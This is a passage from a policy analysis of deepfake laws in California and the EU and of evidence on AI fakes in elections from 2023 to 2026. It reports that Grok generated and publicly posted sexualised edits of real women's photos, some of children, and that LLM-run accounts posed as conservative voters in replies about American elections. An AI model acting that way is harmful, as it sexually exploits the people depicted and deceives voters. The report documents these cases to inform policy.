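California offers the best comparison because in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom was considering bills on elections, sexual images, marking AI content and catastrophic risk at the same time. The same legislature had passed all of them, so differences in their content and in whether they became law are more informative than differences between states would be.

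On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom of California signed three election bills (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024). AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material during set periods, and to give users a way to report it. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing deceptive material about candidates, officials and elections, and took effect immediately because the presidential election was fewer than 50 days away. AB 2355 required political advertisements to disclose when AI had generated or substantially altered their content.

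None of the three laws imposes a duty on the company whose model made the fake. Most of the world's leading AI developers are in California, so a lack of companies to regulate can't be the reason. Legislative habit may be a better explanation. Election law already deals with advertisers and campaign committees, and California had passed a law against election deepfakes in 2019, years before anyone campaigned about a deepfake supply chain.

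Other states also regulated AI-made media in campaigns and advertisements. StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs three bills curbing AI use in political campaigns* (2024) reported that "dozens" had similar legislation, but did not distinguish bills from enacted laws.

Most of the state bills attributed to concern about the New Hampshire calls must already have been under way when the calls went out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), wrote that this concern had led at least 14 states to introduce bills. But the news article it cites appeared on 22 January 2024, the day after the calls, which was too soon for 14 legislatures to have responded.

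### What the courts did to them

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, sued California after making a spoof advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X also brought challenges. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Newsom signed it, so the law had little effect on the election that had made it urgent.

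The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2655 first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the decision on 6 August 2025, the day after the hearing. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) based the decision on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post and that states can't override. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any such service, and Judge Mendez did not rule on the free speech question.

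Mendez did answer that question for AB 2839 later that month. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepts much of the campaigners' premise. He found that political deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in addressing them. But a state that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means that will work, and he didn't think California had done so.

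The law was one-sided because it penalised fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's prospects but not fakes that flattered the candidate. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue over it, even if it had deceived nobody, and could also sue people who had only reposted it. Satirists were exempt only if they added a disclaimer, which would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". The law was also too vague. When he asked the state's lawyer whether it covered the Harris parody that had started the case, the lawyer took no position.

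Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one against false statements about when, where or how to vote, or one that let only the candidates harmed sue. He also thought fact-checking might help, and cited an expert for the plaintiffs who had named Grok, the chatbot on X, as a tool already doing it, though within five months Grok was at the centre of a deepfake scandal.

Formally, the order protects only the three plaintiffs. But Mendez found the law unconstitutional in all its applications, so California would have trouble enforcing it against anyone else. By January 2026, the Vermont legislature's papers for its own bill on synthetic media in elections included a copy of the ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

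Neither ruling concerned developers, and a duty on them might be more likely to survive a legal challenge. Section 230 protects a service against liability for material that somebody else provides, so a company whose own model generated the picture would find that defence harder to use. Requiring a hidden mark in the file also wouldn't interfere with satire. ControlAI's tougher proposal, which would require developers to refuse some requests, looks more vulnerable because it would also block some lawful speech.

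### Duties to mark AI-made media

Two days after signing the election bills, Newsom signed SB 942, the strongest candidate for a law imposing duties on developers that concern about elections helped to pass. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applied to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users.

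When such a system generates a picture, video or sound recording, it must embed a hidden record of the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The company must also offer a free tool that reads the record. If it licenses the system to another firm, the contract must require that firm to keep the marking. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only the days, a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a very small sum for a large AI developer.

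Elections were only part of the argument for California's AI transparency bill. The Assembly committee named pornography, scams and election disinformation, in that order. In its section on politics, it asserted that fake audio had influenced the Slovak election of 2023, and discussed the New Hampshire calls. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, gave political misinformation and deepfakes as reasons for it in his office's *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*. But Newsom signed it together with two bills on sexual deepfakes, one aimed at people who make and distribute them and the other at platforms. The California Governor's Office announced all three under the heading *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024).

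The emphasis changed again later. When Newsom signed an amendment in October 2025, Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* mentioned scammers first. In August 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) mentioned the threat to the election before the threat to pensioners' savings. A marking duty is relevant to all these worries, so its supporters could lead with whichever was in the news. The election argument was useful, but the bill could probably have passed without it, since the state senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1.

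The committee's list of supporters in June 2024 contains only PERK Advocacy and the Transparency Coalition. The absence of anyone from the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes isn't surprising, since Miotti and Wasil had called watermarks inadequate. The committee also noted that a screenshot can remove a watermark, and that someone can run a genuine photograph through an AI system and get back an almost identical image marked as AI-made. A politician could use such a mark to dismiss a real picture.

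The 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start to August 2026 and widened the law. From January 2027, websites that let Californians download AI models may not knowingly offer ones that don't mark their output. Covering sites that host open-weight models brings the law closer to the supply chain in ControlAI's paper. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, removes the million-user threshold, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Under the same law, developers don't have to monitor what licensees do with their systems, whereas ControlAI had wanted companies to watch for misuse.

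Europe has a similar rule in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers must mark AI-made text, images, video and sound in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and official guidelines and a voluntary code support them, according to the law firm COBALT (2026). FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation, says systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

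The alarm of 2023 and 2024 influenced the European rule less than its timing suggests. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already required people to disclose deepfakes. Negotiators later added the marking duty on providers, and the Act's preamble cites the risks of misinformation, manipulation, fraud and impersonation as reasons for it. Another passage links the marks to large platforms' duty to reduce risks to elections, so elections were also part of the reason.

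The two laws also influenced each other. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules said in Becker's press release that California's law had been "instrumental" in negotiating them. Press releases tend to be generous with praise, but the two laws' duties are very similar and began within days of each other.

AI safety advocates weren't satisfied. Tsalidis, like Miotti and Wasil, objected that disclosure does very little about sexual deepfakes.

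### Sexual images, Grok and the European ban

At first, the argument from sexual deepfakes led to duties on the same kinds of people as the argument from election deepfakes. Girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. The Act binds only publishers and platforms, and places no duties on the company that trained the image model.

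Around the turn of 2026, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. They replied to women's posts by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images were of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations.

Musk's companies had trained the model, offered it to the public and run the platform on which the pictures spread, so there was little question of which company to hold responsible. Most arguments about deepfakes assume that the developer is further from the harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not require platforms to remove such images until May 2026, and removal is a poor remedy when the platform's own chatbot can make another picture in seconds.

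The EU was already amending the AI Act, mostly to give companies more time to comply with other parts of it. After the scandal, legislators added the ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes, which also covers child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, who co-led the work in the European Parliament, said such apps exist to humiliate and objectify people, "overwhelmingly women". The Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026) gives 8 July 2026 as the date of adoption. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) noted that the final text appeared nine days before some of the old deadlines.

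This ban is the measure in the table closest to what Miotti and Wasil proposed, because it requires prevention rather than labelling. It has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early for evidence of whether it works.

Elections played no visible part in it. Unlike election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes had identifiable victims, and hardly anyone defended them as free speech. Developers could also block them more easily.

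### SB 1047 and the deepfake coalition

SB 1047 resembled ControlAI's deepfake proposal more closely than did any of the deepfake laws Newsom signed. It would have bound the developers of the largest AI models and the companies renting them computing power. A developer would have been liable if its model caused a disaster, unless it had taken appropriate precautions. But the disasters the bill covered were attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it did nothing about fake pictures or voices.

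Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on the cost and amount of computing needed to train them, not whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the public might get a false sense of security. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

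His veto message began with bills he had received on "current, rapidly evolving risks", including misinformation, deepfakes and threats to the democratic process, and ended with the dozen or more he had signed on "specific, known risks". On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office (2024) listed the deepfake laws among his achievements.

This counts against the idea of deepfakes as an entry point. Newsom treated deepfakes as a risk that a sensible governor regulates, and contrasted them with the risks SB 1047 addressed. The deepfake laws may even have made his veto easier by letting him show that he was not soft on AI companies, but the message can't prove this, and he had other reasons to refuse. Google, Meta, OpenAI and investors opposed the bill, as did senior Democrats including Nancy Pelosi, the victim of the best-known cheap fake.

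The advocates have more to show on alliances. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, both partners in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign SB 1047, according to letters obtained by The Verge (*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety*, 2024). Encode Justice, another partner, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women among their supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

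Both organisations connected the bill to their own concerns. SAG-AFTRA wrote about members who had suffered from fake pornography and the theft of their likenesses, though SB 1047 would not have stopped either. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, relied on expert warnings about the dangers of AI and expected those dangers to fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. She told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable.

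It is harder to say whether the deepfake campaign caused this. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike partly over AI in 2023, before the coalition existed, and might well have backed the bill anyway. SEIU, a large service workers' union that the coalition doesn't name as a partner, also backed it. The National Organization for Women is a better example of the campaign's possible influence. It had earlier supported bans on sexual deepfakes, and the Future of Life Institute lists an interview on the subject between its president, Max Tegmark, and Nunes. Seven months after the campaign began, Nunes's organisation asked the governor to sign the bill, which was about AI catastrophe.

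If deepfakes led anyone to support AI safety rules, it was allies like this one. But Nunes had come to the issue because of sexual abuse, and elections had little to do with it. The alliance also failed to get the bill signed.

Someone can fear what advanced AI may do to humanity and still oppose rules on deepfakes of politicians. Musk, for example, supported SB 1047, but his company X went to court against AB 2655.

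### The frontier laws that followed

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). This is a much lighter duty than the one he had rejected, because companies mainly have to disclose incidents and how they handle catastrophic risk.

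SB 53 came out of the fight over SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed that bill, Wiener said he looked forward to working with an AI safety group Newsom had set up, and then returned with a bill about transparency. A coalition including the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California urged Newsom to sign it, pointing mainly to social media rather than to deepfakes or elections. StateScoop reported that the coalition saw social media as a case of regulators acting too late.

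New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also impose duties on the largest developers because of catastrophic risk. Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent safety audit every year, starting in 2028 according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal guide. The advocates got frontier laws by arguing for them directly. Earlier work on deepfakes may have given them contacts and practice, but no provision of the laws depends on that work.

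### Deepfake laws and the attempt to block state AI rules

Deepfake laws also helped the advocates in a way they probably hadn't planned. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban could have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act useless before either had passed.

Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws needed examples of laws that people would miss, and deepfake laws were an obvious choice. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress in defence of state rules against AI-generated explicit material and against deepfakes meant to mislead voters. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from voice cloning, led the effort to remove the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

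Election deepfakes were therefore one argument among several, alongside children's safety and musicians' livelihoods, and it is impossible to know how many votes they changed. Still, in this case popular laws about fakes helped protect less familiar laws about catastrophic risks.

Axios reported in September that the Trump administration and leading Republicans still wanted a pause on state AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal law to override many of them. The order listed several kinds of state law that the federal law should spare, including laws on child safety but not laws on election deepfakes.

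## What AI fakes did in elections from 2023 to 2026

Researchers found fewer deceptive deepfakes in the 2024 elections than most forecasters had expected, and no good evidence that any changed a national result. AI-made advertising grew enormously in the 2026 American midterms, when candidates and their allies paid to broadcast it.

### Counts for 2024

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their sceptical 2023 forecast against all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They called a case deceptive if somebody had used AI to make people believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something he hadn't. They did not count parodies, openly translated speeches or wrong answers from chatbots as deceptive.

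Half of the 78 cases were not deceptive. The most common harmless use was campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want only to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. The 39 deceptive cases included four financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political cases worldwide.

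Kapoor and Narayanan had a prediction to defend, and classifying intent is subjective. But anyone can check their classifications against WIRED's list, and they corrected an early version of the essay that said "most" when the figure was half.

Seventy-eight is a small number for a year in which well over a billion people voted, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the database may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, the last instalment of an American tally, describes how its researchers looked for news stories that ran under the same or similar titles on several websites, and read every one. All these lists depend on a journalist noticing the fake and writing about it. A cloned voice speaking Gujarati in a family WhatsApp group would probably never appear in any of them, so the totals are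 minimums.

The ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes is better evidence than raw counts, since fact-checkers who can't see into private chats presumably miss both kinds there. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the American election, found seven cheap fakes for every AI-made item. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. Journalists were looking hard for AI in 2024, which if anything should have lowered these ratios.

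The Alan Turing Institute, which counted only fakes that had gone viral, confirmed 16 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the engineers' professional body, IET (2024). The Strategist's *AI disinformation* reports that most of the misleading British items came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling.

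Counting viral cases is a better way to judge the effect of deepfakes on a national result than on a single constituency. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, cites BBC reporting on a network of X users who spread deepfakes of British politicians, including Labour's Wes Streeting. Streeting held his seat by 528 votes, so he would have lost if the fakes had moved 265 of his supporters to his nearest rival. There is no evidence that they changed anyone's vote, but in a seat that close, an effect on the result would be very hard to rule out.

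### The American campaign of 2024

The Institute's researchers found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the United States, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the study, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). The most common fakes showed a candidate saying or doing something scandalous. Others contained made-up celebrity endorsements or made foreign propaganda look like an American news site. One made a Secret Service agent appear to smirk during the attempt to assassinate Trump.

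The researchers traced how three of the best-known fakes spread. The ten most influential accounts sharing a parody of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. Sharing peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Of the ten most influential accounts sharing the Secret Service video, three belonged to news organisations and a fourth to a fact-checker. These four clearly said the video was fake, but they also showed it to more people.

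The same summary includes a survey in which 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. The survey doesn't show how many people changed sides, or in which direction. People are also poor judges of what influenced their vote, and someone who disliked Musk a little more after seeing the Harris parody could have said yes.

In January 2025, Stockwell reported no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected the result of any election the Institute had followed. This finding does not rule out small effects, or effects the researchers had no means of detecting.

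Other reviewers largely agreed. Carr and Köhler (2024) wrote in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, for the Munich Security Conference, that AI disinformation was "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Harvard's Ash Center (2024) asked three scholars in May about threats to the elections, and at the end of the year they agreed that most of the fears had not come true.

### What the companies saw

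AI companies and platforms can see who is using their tools and how many real people respond, which journalists can't. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive or malicious operations that used its models since the start of the year, and that the ones aimed at elections had not gone viral or built a lasting audience. Meta said in December that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections.

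Both companies sell or promote AI and had an interest in reassuring findings. OpenAI also sees only its own customers, so its figures would miss anyone running an open-weight model at home. Still, Microsoft was more willing to report bad news and described a similar pattern. In April it said a Chinese operation was behind deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, that had spread around the January election there. According to Carr and Köhler, this was the first case Microsoft had confirmed of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. By August, Microsoft had seen nearly all the foreign actors it followed try AI, and many had gone back to simple edits and false captions. The Atlantic Council (2024), which cites Microsoft's work, added that people treated most deepfakes as memes rather than evidence.

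OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused 250,000 requests for pictures of the presidential candidates, their running mates and Biden in the month before the American election. Most of those users were probably having fun, and they could try another image generator. But the number is thousands of times larger than any list of known fakes, which suggests that a developer's block can affect a great many people even without a law. The refusals are also a reason to read the low counts of fakes with some caution, because developers were already preventing some from being made.

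AI-written text is harder to count than AI-generated pictures. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to other people's posts about American elections while posing as conservatives. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times since March, an average of about 190 posts each. These replies are not deepfakes and would not appear in most of the lists above. They are closer to the concern Sam Altman had raised in the Senate, though the bots replied publicly rather than befriending voters one by one.

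### Slovakia

Slovakia is the most likely place for a deepfake to have swung a national election, if one ever has. Two days before the vote of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist rigging the election by buying votes. Both said it was fake. The recording was hard to rebut because it appeared during the official quiet period before polling, when campaigning and much of the usual coverage stop. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then beat Šimečka's by 23% to 18%.

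Two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but their error is not evidence that the recording affected the vote. Exit polls survey people who have already voted, and those people could have heard the recording before voting. If it changed their votes, the polls should have reflected that.

Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about 148,000 votes, so for the recording to account for the gap, some 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico. A smaller shift might still have decided whether Fico took office, since his coalition had only 79 of the 150 seats. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik objected in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that the popular account ignored why Slovak voters were so receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. No survey seems to have established how many voters heard the recording and believed it before they voted, so its effect will probably remain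 unknown.

### Romania

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly led the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the round. Its reasons included the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, and money from undeclared sources.

Intelligence files that the president declassified two days before the ruling described a coordinated network of TikTok accounts, payments to influencers, and Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing on his campaign. The videos that made him famous showed the real Georgescu. AI may have helped somebody run the accounts, and TikTok's recommendation software, which is a form of AI, determined who saw the videos. But no deepfake of a candidate is known to have affected the result or been part of the case for annulling it.

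The suspected online manipulation in Romania is serious, but it is a poor example of what the deepfake campaigners warned about. Even if ControlAI's proposed duties had applied to every developer of image and voice models, the first round would very likely have gone the same way.

### Bangladesh, India and Indonesia

On election day in Bangladesh in January 2024, fake videos circulated that showed two independent candidates withdrawing from the race. A deepfake released that late is especially harmful because there is no time left to correct it. One of the two candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar, won her seat anyway. The national outcome was never in doubt, because the main opposition party had boycotted the election.

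*Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with 72 people who made online content or tracked manipulation in Taiwan and India. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials among them had expected people to use AI mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but had seen few. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, said Indians had used deepfakes for two things, reaching voters and making political memes. The Taiwanese interviews took place around the January vote and the Indian ones just after counting, so memories were fresh. But interviews can't show how common these uses were, and these people could describe only what they had noticed.

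One of the more effective Indian fakes was made without AI. Somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

AI may have helped a winning candidate most in Indonesia. Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom many accuse of human rights abuses, campaigned with a chubby, cuddly cartoon of himself that his team made with AI. He won in February 2024 with almost 59% of the vote. Nobody could mistake the cartoon for a photograph, so it was not a deepfake. Nobody has separated its effect from that of his running mate, the popular outgoing president's son. None of the four forecast claims really covers this use of AI. Forecasters worried about fakes that would make people believe false things about a candidate, and paid much less attention to AI that would make a candidate seem nicer.

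### Harms that the headline forecasts left out

The clearest victims of political deepfakes in Britain were women. Stockwell told Parliament that people had made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom described feeling distressed and sick. Stockwell feared that more such cases would put women off standing for office. In the United States, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported in December 2024 that it had found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress on websites that host such material. The deepfakes depicted 26 members, 25 of them women.

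Several mentions can refer to the same image, so this number can't be compared with WIRED's 78 cases. But it suggests that deepfakes of politicians in 2024 appeared mostly outside campaign material. It is hard to find out whether any woman decided against a political career because of them, since there is no record of people who chose not to run.

Fear of AI also did harm. Mark Matlock, a Reform party candidate in the British election, had a profile picture that looked edited with AI, and people online decided that he did not exist. He received abuse and had to tell journalists that he was real. Stockwell blamed persistent exaggeration of the AI threat for creating conditions in which such theories thrive. This is only one case, but a campaign that tells voters that convincing fakes are everywhere will probably lead some of them to mistake real things for fakes.

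Stockwell also found social media users who couldn't tell whether election material was real. An earlier experiment suggests that uncertainty may be a more typical result of a deepfake than deception. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. Participants were more likely to end up uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

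### Evidence on the liar's dividend

In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd that met her plane in Detroit, although thousands of people had been there and there were many recordings. This differs a little from the usual liar's dividend, since Trump was dismissing pictures that flattered an opponent rather than ones that embarrassed him. Gilbert + Tobin note that some Americans likewise dismissed Biden's televised address about leaving the race as fake, citing the colour of his skin. Neither claim seems to have persuaded many people who didn't already want to believe it.

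An Indian case fits the definition better. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked recordings in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption were AI fakes. The news site Rest of World consulted experts, who thought one of the two clips was authentic. Thiagarajan lost the finance ministry within weeks but stayed in the government, so he gained little, if anything, by calling the recordings fake.

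Cases like these can't show how many voters accept the excuse. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician denied the story, for example by calling it fake news or a deepfake. Others read an apology or no response.

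When participants had only read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician, even among people of the other party, and did better than apologising or keeping quiet. It mostly failed when they had seen a video. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

These experiments are the best evidence on the liar's dividend, and they only partly support the warnings about it. The dividend exists, but in these experiments it protected politicians mainly against written reports, which people could call fake long before there were deepfakes. It hardly protected them against video, where deepfakes should have helped most. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before most people had seen a good AI video, so someone would need to repeat them with today's public before anyone relied on the finding about video.

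### The elections of 2025

More than 100 national elections took place in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) reviews new ways people misused AI in them. Criminals used the elections to run financial scams, and others tried to keep voters at home. Propagandists tried to plant false material where chatbots would pick it up and repeat it. Some political parties made matters worse.

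A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, somebody released a fake television news report in which the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announced that she was withdrawing. The fake copied the national broadcaster's presenters as well as the candidate. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote. As in Bangladesh, we know only that the fake did not defeat the candidate. In a landslide, she might have lost a few thousand votes to it without anyone noticing.

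### The American midterms of 2026

By 2026 American parties were using AI in their advertisements, and the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, began to count such advertisements. Its staff followed up press reports, searched for advertisements with AI disclosures, and watched for AI-made visuals and deepfakes in the material they already monitored. They used spending estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company.

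| Reported | AI advertisements found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| 12 November 2026 | No number given | $187 million |

The first two rows come from Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The third combines the spending in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) with the tally in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The last comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* by Deck (2026), who credits the journalism institute Poynter. Part of the steep rise is due to timing, because campaigns always spend most in the final weeks.

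Deck puts the total at more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, gives the 2024 total as about $50,000, which is so small that one missed advertisement could change the ratio greatly. The average AI advertisement in the September count had about half a million dollars behind it. If the researchers had missed one of that size in 2024, the increase would be about 340-fold, still a very large rise in two years.

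Only some of the money went to deepfakes. Wesleyan counted any advertisement generated or enhanced with AI, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to inventing a speech for a Senate candidate. Some of these uses, such as generating a picture of a wheat field, do not mislead voters about anything important. Without a separate total for deepfakes, the $187 million is an upper limit on deepfake spending among the known advertisements, and probably well above the actual amount. Wesleyan calls its list an undercount, however, so the total for all AI advertising was higher.

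Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. In September, the undisclosed share was 69% of the advertisements and 78% of the spending. No federal rule requires disclosure. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers found AI advertisements partly by searching for the disclosure. An advertisement without one was listed only if it looked suspicious to a journalist or a coder.

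Republican candidates and their allies accounted for 80% of the AI advertisements in September, and Deck put their share at 90% after the election. Pro-Democratic sponsors had paid for 11% of the advertisements on Wesleyan's September list, so Shuham went a little too far in writing that Democrats were "shunning" AI advertisements.

The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative non-profit released AI-made advertisements that skewed his words and positions. Talarico responded by making AI an issue. In one advertisement, he walked through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks on him and said he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent, Ken Paxton, was bad enough. Another advertisement carried the label "Made by humans,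 not AI."

Talarico beat Paxton. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the election that Republican strategists, whose party had suffered heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Paxton's defeat doesn't establish the headline's claim that the advertisements didn't sway voters. He might have lost by more without them, or won if Talarico hadn't been able to complain about them. Finding out would require comparing voters who saw an AI advertisement with similar voters who didn't, ideally by choosing at random who saw it. No such estimate for 2026 seems to have appeared in the month since the vote.

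The claim about trust also came back in September 2026, when *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' worry that voters would begin to doubt what was real. The headline on the page called it "the AI election", a name Nancy Gibbs had already given to the 2024 election.

### The four forecasts, marked

In 2024, cheap fakes far outnumbered deepfakes wherever someone compared the two, which contradicts the volume claim. No such comparison exists for 2026. AI-made advertising was plainly far more common in the United States that year than in 2024, so the seven-to-one ratio may no longer hold.

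Researchers looked for a national election in 2024 whose result a deepfake had changed and found none. That is reasonable grounds for saying that the strong version of the claim, that deepfakes would change national results, failed that year. Whether a deepfake changed the result of Slovakia's 2023 election remains unresolved. Researchers didn't measure smaller effects on the 2024 votes, and in most cases couldn't have.

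Sceptics and alarmists have both been too confident about deception and trust. "Unmeasured" in the table means that the necessary study doesn't seem to exist, so the missing evidence supports neither side.

| Claim | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: deepfakes would be everywhere | Not borne out; cheap fakes outnumbered AI items by seven to one in the United States and by more elsewhere | Unmeasured; American AI advertising rose steeply, but no count compares deepfakes with cheap fakes |
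| Deception: many people would believe them | Unmeasured; 48% of Americans in one survey felt influenced, which is a different question | Unmeasured; most known AI advertisements carried no disclosure, but that doesn't show that viewers were fooled |
| Votes: they would change votes or results | Not borne out for national results; unmeasured for smaller effects | Unmeasured; Talarico's victory can't settle it |
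| Trust: people would stop believing real evidence | Unmeasured; there were individual cases of doubt, and earlier experiments gave mixed results | Unmeasured; experts were worried, but worry isn't a measurement |

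## Why the effect was smaller than feared, and whether it was only early

A deepfake can change an election only if somebody makes it and gets it in front of voters, some of those voters believe it, and enough of the believers vote differently to overturn the winner's margin.

Only some of the people who see a fake believe it, and only some of those change their vote. In an invented example, a fake recording of a candidate reaches 100,000 out of a million voters, and a quarter of them believe it. Half of the 25,000 believers were never going to vote for her, so she can lose votes only among the other 12,500. If 4% of those switch to her opponent, she loses 500 votes and the margin moves by 1,000. A more convincing fake might not help much. Even if everyone who saw it believed it, the margin would move by only 4,000, too little to reverse a 51% to 49% result.

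Researchers who think the fear was exaggerated disagree about which step stops most fakes.

| Step | Obstacle | Who emphasises it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the fake | People can make one without AI, so AI adds little | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| Making the fake | Makers fear prosecution or a ruined reputation | *Generative Propaganda* |
| Making and spreading it | AI companies refuse requests; platforms remove or label fakes | People who credit the warnings |
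| Spreading it | Voters have little attention to spare | Williams; Simon and Altay |
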